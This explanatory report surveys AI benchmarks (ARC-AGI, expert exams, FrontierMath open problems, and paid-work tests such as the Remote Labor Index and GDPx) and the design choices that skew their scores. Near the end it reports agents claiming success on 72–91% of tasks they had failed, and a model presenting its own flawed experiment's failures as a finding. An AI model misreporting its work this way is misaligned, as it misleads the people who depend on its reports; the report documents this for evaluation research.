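| 2 | December 2026 | Competition winner (Fields Model) | 91.25% | Private set, offline |
| 3 | March 2026 | Best of four leading models | 0.5% | Semi-private set, no harness |
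| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Semi-private set |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Semi-private set, standard harness |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Semi-private set, provider adapter |
| 3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Standard harness |
| 3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider adapter |
| 3 | December 2026 | Competition winner (Tufa Labs) | 72.56% | Competition games, offline |

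*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports in its December 2026 results that four teams passed 85% on version 2 of ARC-AGI, the target for the grand prize. The winner was Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the winning score came from hidden puzzles. A year earlier, 1,455 teams had submitted 15,154 entries, and none had scored above 24% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The grand prize for version 3 is still unclaimed.

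ARC-AGI-2 no longer separates the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6 at 95.0% and GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. The semi-private set has 120 puzzles, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), so the two scores differ by one puzzle.

The harness still makes a large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3. Under the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize began reporting scores under both after a dispute with OpenAI, which had argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup limited its model's performance. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score under the standard harness, at 81.2%.

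### How the systems solved them

The strongest recent competition entries write a program for each puzzle. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on the version 2 competition's public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model separately write and test programs that turn input grids into output grids. A program can reproduce every example and still be wrong, as the eight-neighbours rule would be in the ring puzzle, so another agent inspects the solutions and revises the answers.

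Like the 2020 winner, this method searches through programs, but the older systems tried combinations with little guidance about which were plausible. A language model can infer from the ring puzzle that the rule probably involves filling enclosed shapes, and write that program first. Chollet designed the puzzles to require inferring a rule from a few examples and checking it, so in this respect the winning method seems to fit the purpose of the test.

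For ARC-AGI-3, Frieder's agents make a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then record in files which rules they have confirmed and which guesses they have ruled out. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, go further and have the model write the rules of each game as a working program. The model checks this program against everything that has happened so far and uses it to try out plans before making real moves. Retrodict, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, similarly requires a rule to account for the game's recorded history before an agent can use moves on it.

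These methods closely match what the designers meant by exploration and modelling. It's less clear how much credit the AI deserves, since people wrote the software that makes the model work this way. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the public games by itself and 85.1% inside a harness that made it predict the result of each batch of moves, although the two tests had different budgets. Zeng and colleagues' 99% is also generous, because they used a second model to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better score.

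ARC Prize had already seen that gains from a harness could be misleading. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other games. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness had supplied a strategy that suited some games, and the model couldn't find one for the others.

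GPT-6 Astra changed this, scoring 62.7% on hidden games with only its own notes to rely on. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact shorthand for the objects in a game, their positions and the order of its planned moves. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, it built its own tools. For tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what it saw. The model was coming up with much of the method that earlier harness builders had put in by hand.

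With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, because AI would need more trial and error. ARC Prize now thinks that leading models tend to either completely miss how a game works or play it about as efficiently as people do.

### How much the systems practised

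The action count covers only the practice a system gets inside a game. Chollet's ratio also includes everything the system learned before the game began, and nobody outside the companies that make commercial models knows how much of that was practice on similar tasks.

ARC Prize suspects that there was a lot of overfitting to versions 1 and 2 of its ARC-AGI benchmark. The report on version 3 explains how this could happen even when the test puzzles stay secret. A developer asks a model to invent new puzzles in the same style, has it solve them, checks the answers automatically and trains it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times would cover the possible puzzles so densely that few test puzzles would be truly new to the model.

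The evidence for this is suggestive. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it gave the model grids of digits without mentioning ARC-AGI or saying which digit stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as in the standard ARC-AGI colour code. It must have seen a lot of ARC-AGI material, but that material could simply have been web pages about a famous benchmark. One trace also can't show how much the exposure raised the model's score.

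Small, specialised systems can also solve some of the puzzles without general ability. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69% on the version 2 competition's public leaderboard after training from scratch. ARC Prize describes another system, CompressARC, that learns only from the puzzle it is solving and solves 20–34% of version 1 but only about 4% of version 2. CompressARC has almost no prior experience, which keeps the denominator of Chollet's ratio small, but it isn't close to human intelligence.

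The large models' progress on ARC-AGI may still be real. ARC Prize believes that reasoning models can adapt to new tasks to some degree, and it credits version 1 with detecting that ability when o3 appeared. Practice on similar puzzles and a real improvement in reasoning could both have raised the scores. ARC-AGI was meant to distinguish between the two, but versions 1 and 2 no longer can. Version 3 is better protected because its private games are designed to differ from the public ones, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games.

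### Do the tasks favour human perception?

People acquire core knowledge through evolution and early childhood, while an AI model has to get it from training. People also see the puzzles as coloured shapes, whereas models have often received them as rows of digits. If someone read out the digits of the ring puzzle one at a time, most people would find it much harder, even though their reasoning would be no worse. A model's low score might likewise reflect difficulty recognising the shapes rather than poor reasoning.

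ARC Prize replies that perception isn't what limits models on version 3. It cites Claude Opus 4.6's jump from 0% to 97.1% on one game as evidence that the model could handle the input format once it had a good strategy. But the Duke harness also let the model run code on its record of past screens. That code could have done some of the perceptual work, so the jump doesn't settle the question.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) tested perception more directly by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of ls20 in different forms. People need about ten actions to finish the level.

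| What the model received | Actions on the opening level |
|---|---|
| Raw grid of 4,096 digits | 200–300, without finishing |
| Picture of the same grid | 12–24 |
| Picture and a description of its layout | 12 |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6 |

The model's results differed greatly between digits and a picture, even though the game's rules were the same. Still, Banwait ran each condition only once, on a single easy level. A further test, on a harder level, is less convincing. The model failed with screenshots alone but finished in six actions after a briefing on what each object did and how the game worked. Banwait treats this as evidence about perception too, but players of version 3 are supposed to work out what the objects do for themselves, so the briefing gave away much of the answer.

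Results from the competition also suggest that perception is only part of the difficulty. Banwait's system, which converts each screen into a list of objects and their spatial relations, scored 16.53 on hidden games. Frieder's system used the same underlying open model, type of graphics card and nine-hour limit, and scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The two scores may not come from the same games, and Frieder's team changed many other things, including the model's training. But in describing the system, the team emphasizes testing and recording rules.

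How much the objection matters depends on what the designer wants to claim. If the claim is that AI can handle an unfamiliar game as well as a person at a screen, then seeing the screen is part of the task, and a model's failure to do so is a fair result. If the claim is about reasoning, a low score is weaker evidence than it looks. The objection does little to weaken the evidence from a pass, since a system that succeeds with input designed for human eyes has also done the reasoning. Before launching a new test, designers could measure the bias by giving the same items to both models and people, once as pictures and once as digits.

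## Choosing questions at the limit of expert knowledge

Some benchmarks use questions that only a few specialists can answer, unlike ARC-AGI, which was designed around tasks that almost anyone can do. By 2024 the best models scored above 90% on MMLU, so harder questions were an obvious way to measure further progress. The best-known benchmarks built from such questions are GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath.

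### Three expert exams

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were pursuing PhDs in these fields. To check that the questions were hard but answerable, the team gave each one to two other experts in the same field and to skilled people from outside it, who could search the web. The experts got 65% right. The outsiders spent an average of more than half an hour per question and got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Developers usually quote scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

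*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers far more subjects, over a hundred in all, from classical ballet to quantum mechanics. Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries wrote the questions for co-authorship of the paper and a share of $500,000 in prizes. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports.

Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, and at most one could answer a multiple-choice question correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met these criteria. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve the questions, and the organizers published 2,500 and kept a separate set private.

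FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Mathematicians wrote and vetted its original problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. It began in 2024 with 300 problems in three tiers, the easiest at undergraduate level, and in 2025 Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model can run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short program. The answer is often a whole number, so a computer can mark it.

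| Benchmark | Questions | Score at launch | Score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 39% (GPT-4, on all 448 questions) | 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 8.0% (o1) | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, with tools) |
| FrontierMath | 300, later 338 | under 2% | 94% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the September scores for the first two exams. All six models in its GPQA comparison scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, a range of about seven questions, so GPQA is saturated. FrontierMath's hardest tier is also saturated, since GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%). Only Humanity's Last Exam still has room for improvement, though less than the gap between current scores and 100%, because some of its official answers are probably wrong.

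OpenAI's role in FrontierMath has caused some suspicion. The company commissioned the original 300 problems and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This access could have helped OpenAI's models, but it can't explain most of the rise in scores, because Anthropic has no such access and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on Tier 4.

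Test conditions also affected the early scores. OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each gave two FrontierMath results, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch got 11% in its own test of o3-mini, according to a comment on the post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*.

### Keeping only what models fail

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, call a benchmark "already dead" if the top model scores 80% on it at launch. They recommend a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. The most direct way to get a score that low is to filter against models, keeping a question only if current models fail it.

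Benchmark designers were already using models to find hard questions before today's chatbots existed. HellaSwag (2019) asked models to pick the most likely continuation of a short passage. Its designers used one program to write wrong endings and another to discard the ones that were easy to spot. For Adversarial NLI (2020), people tried to fool a model with questions about whether one sentence follows from another, in three rounds with increasingly strong models. Dynabench (2021) created a permanent online platform where people write questions to fool models.

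Filtering out the questions a model answers correctly makes the model look worse than it is. Suppose designers have 1,000 candidate questions. A model can never solve 500 of them and solves each of the other 500 half the time, so its true score on the whole pool is 25%. The designers run the model once and keep every question it fails, which leaves the 500 it can never solve and about 250 of the others. The model's first score on these 750 questions is zero because they were chosen for its failures. If it takes the test again, it will solve about half of the 250, or 125 questions, and score about 17%. Anyone comparing the two scores would see a gain of 17 points, even though the model hasn't improved.

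Repeated filtering shrinks this effect. If the designers keep only questions that the model fails *k* times in a row, its expected score on the next run is 0.5 ÷ (2^*k* + 1), or 10% after two runs and 1.5% after five.

Filtering also biases the benchmark against the models used to filter it. Suppose a second model is exactly as good as the first, but the 500 questions it can sometimes solve are independent of the first model's 500. It would score 25% on the 750 questions that survived a single filtering run, eight points higher than the first model.

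Both effects may have influenced the first results on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 had served as filters, yet they scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to random variation between runs, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. OpenAI's o3-mini, which hadn't served as a filter, scored 13.4% on the questions without images. It may have been better at them, but some of its lead could have come from the filtering.

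GPQA's team filtered questions with people instead, which creates the same problem for the human baseline. For Diamond, the team dropped any question that a checking expert missed, so those experts got all the remaining questions right. A fair human score on Diamond would have to come from new experts.

### Wrong answers in the key

Keeping only the questions that models fail also favors questions with wrong official answers. A model that solves such a question correctly gets no credit, so the question looks hard. Suppose each of the 70,000 attempts for Humanity's Last Exam was a separate question, and 3% of them (an invented figure) had wrong official answers. The models would have failed nearly all of these 2,100 questions, which would have made up about 16% of the 13,000 that went on to human review. Reviewers could have caught the errors, but the organizers didn't expect them to check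 a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

The organizers later audited the exam in two rounds of 200 questions each, fixing or removing questions between rounds. They estimated that experts still disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. For biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count. A disagreement doesn't always mean the answer is wrong. In several cases, confirming the answer required something only one reviewer knew of, such as a decades-old paper.

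Errors like these limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If all the disputed answers were wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Claude Fable 5.1's 65% would mean that it had solved about 77% of the questions with correct answer keys. A score well above 85% would be suspicious, since the model would have to be reproducing the exam's mistakes.

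FrontierMath had more errors, even though specialists had vetted every problem. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected version in June, with 135 of the 350 problems fixed and 12 removed (42% in total). In one public example, the error was in the question, and several models got no credit for correctly solving the problem as written, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

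In April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% on the first three tiers, according to parse.bot's *epoch.ai API*, which republishes Epoch's results. If a third of the answers were unusable, a perfect solver would have scored only about 67%, so the model was already most of the way to the highest achievable score.

According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose across the board after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The errors therefore did little harm to comparisons between models, but they badly misled anyone using the scores to judge how much mathematics the models still couldn't do.

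FrontierMath may not be unusual. Epoch reviewed eight other benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### A high score without human-level ability

No single person could pass Humanity's Last Exam. One question requires knowledge of hummingbird anatomy, another requires the latest research on how medieval scholars pronounced Biblical Hebrew, and few people are likely to know both. On GPQA, even people who were highly skilled in their own fields scored only 34% on questions outside them. The natural human comparison for an exam this broad is a large panel of specialists, each answering only the questions in their own field.

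If human-level means as good as a typical adult, a system could reach that level and still score close to zero on these exams, so a low score doesn't rule out human-level ability. A high score shows that a system has rare knowledge, but not that it can do what most people can. For example, a model could know about the hummingbird's tendons and still fail to plan the trips in Errands.

The format of the questions also limits what a pass can show, since much expert work doesn't end in an exact answer that a program can mark. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam were instructed to give a score of zero to questions that ask for a proof, an explanation or a new theory, because the organizers couldn't mark the answers properly. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* draws on its author's experience of helping to choose problems for mathematics competitions with numerical answers, where it was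 surprisingly hard to write ones that needed as much creativity as a proof. A model can also sometimes get the right number by spotting a pattern that it couldn't prove.

Phan and colleagues say a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that a system could do research independently or was an AGI. Expert-level performance on such questions is still a substantial claim, and a corrected version of the exam could support it.

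### Problems that nobody has solved

Once models could answer most questions with known answers, some designers turned to unsolved problems. Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems lists problems that working mathematicians proposed and an editorial board approved. It had 50 problems in July 2026. The board sorts them into four levels of importance, from "Moderately Interesting" to "Breakthrough".

Nobody can write an answer key for an unsolved problem, but some solutions are easy to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid with 668 rows of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. A computer can check a proposed grid almost instantly, but there are far too many possible grids to try. Three people working with Anthropic's Claude found a valid grid in August 2026. Each problem on Epoch's list comes with a program, called a verifier,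 that checks proposed solutions.

Testing AI on unsolved problems avoids several weaknesses of expert exams. A model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist, and errors in an answer key can't limit its score. Each success also adds to human knowledge. A fixed list of problems also shows how often AI fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI's successes in mathematics get announced while its failures don't. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, many of them partial, after trying about 4,000, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Without the number of attempts, nobody could have calculated the success rate of about 9%.

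Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that 10% to 40% of the unsolved problems on its list have no solution that its verifiers could accept. A verifier can check whether a proposed object works, but it can't confirm that no such object exists. This way of checking answers also excludes most of mathematics, where the goal is to prove a general statement rather than find an object. Epoch removes each problem from the active list once someone solves it, so it doesn't publish percentage scores for models.

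Epoch AI removed two problems from the list because their verifiers might miss correct solutions, according to its *FrontierMath*. It also removed a problem about hypergraphs as too unimportant, after AI had solved it. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, that problem was the first on the list that AI solved, and the mathematician who proposed it had planned to publish the solution.

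Even when a solution is correct, it can be unclear whether to credit people or AI. When a team of people using AI solved a long-standing algebra problem in August, Epoch credited the people, because one of them said it was practically impossible to separate their ideas from the AI's. In September, Epoch introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was instrumental but didn't work alone. It suggests that anyone who has to choose between "human" and "AI" should count these as AI solutions.

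Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark avoids some of these difficulties. It consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or helped popularize, all unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose those he considered the hardest and most interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A false conjecture is therefore still a solvable task, and the problems don't each need their own verifier.

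Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. One of these was a problem from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious one. It concerns how small the largest member can be in a set of whole numbers where every selection of members has a different sum. Astra showed that the largest member can be smaller than Erdős had conjectured.

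These extra attempts also show that a model can solve a real question only about half the time, as in the filtering example. Astra disproved the 1931 conjecture in two of four attempts, and it proved two others in only one of three attempts each.

Requiring a Lean proof probably makes the scores too low. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of that length came from proving a known result that Lean's library didn't yet include. A model may therefore find a correct argument but run out of money before writing it in Lean.

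The First Proof project uses research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so the organizers know that a short solution exists. In October 2026 thirty expert reviewers spent two days grading proofs from five AI systems on ten problems. The best system solved nine and GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven, according to First Proof (2026). The reviewers could also judge things a computer can't easily check, such as citations, which were adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. But experts have to repeat this work for every new system, and ten problems are too few to separate models that are close in ability.

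None of these designs measures the distance to human-level ability very well. The human score on an unsolved problem is zero when the test begins, so a model that solves one has done something no person had managed, but a model that solves none may still be as good as most mathematicians. The supply of such problems is also shrinking quickly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens in the months before December 2026. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic settled with the help of internal Claude models.

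By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Later models may learn the published proofs in training, so Epoch suggests comparing those models only on conjectures that were still unsolved when their training data ended. That would leave 51 conjectures for a model whose training data ended on October 29. Earlier models would already have failed on those 51, which brings back the filtering problem.

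## Choosing tasks from paid work

Few people are paid to solve coloured grids or settle Erdős's conjectures, so a high score on either is weak evidence of which jobs AI could do. Some designers take their tasks from paid work instead. These tasks come with a client who wanted the result, a price, and often a professional's finished work to compare with the AI's. They are also directly relevant to the economic definitions of AGI.

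Benchmarks built from paid work can give very different results. In February 2026, the top score was 74% on OpenAI's GDPval and about 4% on the Remote Labor Index, although both compare AI with professionals on work done at a computer. Some of that difference comes from choices the designers made before testing any model.

### Deciding which work counts

A designer first has to define the population of work, meaning all the tasks the sample should represent. It could be everything Americans do at a computer, everything freelancers sell online, or everything one office does in a month.

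The designer also has to decide how much weight to give each kind of task. Suppose a courier firm's dispatchers spend a week on 100 route plans at ten minutes each, ten complaints at an hour each, and one contract negotiation that takes ten hours. An AI system handles every route plan and nothing else. It has done 90% of the tasks, 45% of the hours and one of the three kinds of work, and a journalist could report any of these figures as the share of the job that AI can do.

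In real data too, the share of projects a system completes can be higher than its share of their total value. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best system at the benchmark's launch completed 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so the system did only 1.2% of the work by value.

The designer also needs briefs and files. Experts can write them for the test, as they did for GDPval, or the designer can buy real ones, as the Remote Labor Index team did. A real brief shows what a client asked for, while an expert writing one for a stranger may tidy it up. But freelancers received an average of $41 for each old project, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, wonder what realistic detail might be missing because the pay gave people little reason to supply it.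 Removing private information from a bought project can also make the task simpler than the original.

Finally, someone has to judge the output as a client or employer would, without giving partial credit as an examiner can. A client who ordered an eight-minute video and received only eight seconds, as happened in one Remote Labor Index project, will reject it even if those eight seconds are good.

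### The dispute over share of GDP

According to Brand and Burnham, OpenAI built GDPval from the top down, starting with the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP) and picking 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote from a spreadsheet and a client's request. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of these comparisons.

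GDP determined which industries GDPval covers, but not how much each occupation counts. Because every occupation has 30 tasks, a small profession affects a plain average as much as one that employs millions.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, released a rival benchmark called GDPx in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it is a mistake to base a general benchmark on share of GDP or the government's list of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from the sectors that can profit most from the best models. GDPx therefore covers 11 domains, including chip design, biology, finance, law and AI research itself, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

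Agents' Last Exam, from Dawn Song's team at the University of California, Berkeley, is one of the benchmarks that SemiAnalysis criticizes for choosing domains by GDP or occupation. It covers 55 fields of non-physical work. According to Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved nothing on the hardest tier soon after its release. GPT-6 Astra may have done better, since OpenAI later listed the exam among that model's state-of-the-art results.

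| Benchmark | Work it covers | Where the tasks come from | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations in nine large industries | Experts wrote 1,320 tasks | 74% wins and ties (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 23 categories of freelance work | 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers | 15.8% of projects (July 2026) |
| GDPx | 11 domains where SemiAnalysis expects AI to be most valuable | 206 tasks made with 14 specialist data companies | 19.3% (November 2026) |

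SemiAnalysis has a good argument if the goal is to rank the best models. Customers won't pay for the most expensive model to do work that a cheap one already does well, so a buyer learns little from a benchmark that includes a lot of that work. But someone who wants to know how much of the economy's work AI can do needs to include the insurance office's work. A perfect score on GDPx wouldn't answer that question. The choice of domains also depends on a forecast of where the money will be, which could be wrong.

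GDPx's low scores partly reflect how its designers count refusals and partial successes. Opus 5.5 led with 12% at launch, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by November 26 (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Safety filters sometimes stop the leading models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and those tasks count as failures. Law and finance tasks earn either full credit or none. SemiAnalysis publishes a second ranking that drops the three filtered domains and gives partial credit, and it considers either ranking defensible. An employer who needs biology work done would prefer the first, because a refused task is still undone, while a researcher who wants to know what the model can do would prefer the second.

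### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, and removed those that wouldn't fit a standard test. For example, local photography needs a person on site, and search-engine optimization takes weeks to show results. That left 43 categories, of which 23 appear in the final benchmark.

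The team recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and collected 550 projects from them. After several rounds of review and some additions from other sources, the final set had 240 projects, 230 of which the team keeps private. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few long ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. One public project is a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations, and another is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

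Three people judge each AI submission against the professional's, and the majority decides. They consider whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job, and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. The team first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but almost all the work was bad enough to reject. Two judges who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The 94.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how reliably people will judge submissions that are close to acceptable. Mazeika and colleagues also expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

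In the first round, the judges found corrupted files in 17.6% of submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and poor quality in 45.6%. Some submissions had more than one of these problems. Some floor plans didn't match the client's sketches, and one house changed its appearance from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, writing and data visualization.

Scores rose quickly after that. The July 2026 results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

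| Date | System | Projects done acceptably | Equivalent number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

With 240 projects, the 95% margin of error around Fable 5's score is about five points either way, so the increase since launch is far too big to be due to chance. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which may score even higher.

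Part of the increase comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham say models originally had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics chip for projects that needed one. A second AI agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run. Better conditions probably don't explain the whole increase, since an earlier round of improvements to the software and time limits had left the top score at about 4%.

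The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It set the agent's strictness so that its pass rate for older models matched the human judges' 3.3%, then used the agent to grade two newer models.

| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it might be good enough for comparing them, but it was a poor guide to how much work they could do. It could miss flaws like those in one bathroom project, where the client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned room. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents still have trouble operating that kind of software.

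Even a score of 100% wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work. The benchmark leaves out jobs that require talking with the client, such as tutoring, and jobs done in a team, such as managing a project. Judges also need to see or hear the result in a web browser, which favours design, video and audio over work such as back-end programming.

### Testing AI on one office's work

Anson Ho's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) draws on a much smaller population of tasks, the work of Epoch AI's own staff. In a first attempt in February, Ho gave AI agents three real tasks: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing a newsletter article, and copying a finished article into two publishing systems. The agents failed all three. Claude Opus 4.5 received about forty comments on its article over two rounds, and Ho would still have preferred to start from scratch.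 ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text of an article but made up the footnotes.

In October Epoch published a larger version, the first of its Epoch Automation Reports. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received roughly the context that a new employee would, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. The graders used a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the rubric on average.

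Hong and colleagues say that a submission scoring 65% still fails the task, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these submissions if a human employee had made it. A model may meet only the easy rubric items, and missing one item can make the others worthless. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A report on an experiment like that could be well written, be correctly formatted and meet most of a rubric, but still reach the wrong conclusion.

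An average score also doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across tasks. Two models would both score 65% if one did 65% of tasks perfectly and made no progress on the rest, while the other met 65% of the requirements on every task. An office could give most of its tasks to the first model if it knew which ones the model could do, but it would have to fix every piece of work from the second.

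Repairing an AI's work can still be quicker than doing the task from scratch, so a failed task may save someone time. How much it saves depends on how easily a person can find the mistakes. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which covers office workflows that run across several apps, cites an analysis of how often agents reported success on tasks they had failed. Claude Opus did so in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Zapier, which sells workflow software, counts a task as passed only if the model meets every requirement, and uses partial credit only to diagnose problems.

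Newer models have also fallen short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. The two named in the title were then the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. All of this evidence comes from a handful of tasks at one research institute, so it doesn't show how the models would do at an accounting firm.

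### What happens when a mastered task disappears

Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from its October evaluation because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Dropping the task makes sense if the goal is to find where AI still falls short, but it makes results harder to compare over time.

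Suppose an office has 12 tasks, and this year's model scores 100% on one and 65% on each of the other 11. Next year's model masters six more tasks and still scores 65% on the remaining five. If the designers drop every mastered task, the reported score is 65% in both years, even though the average across all 12 tasks rises from 68% to 85%.

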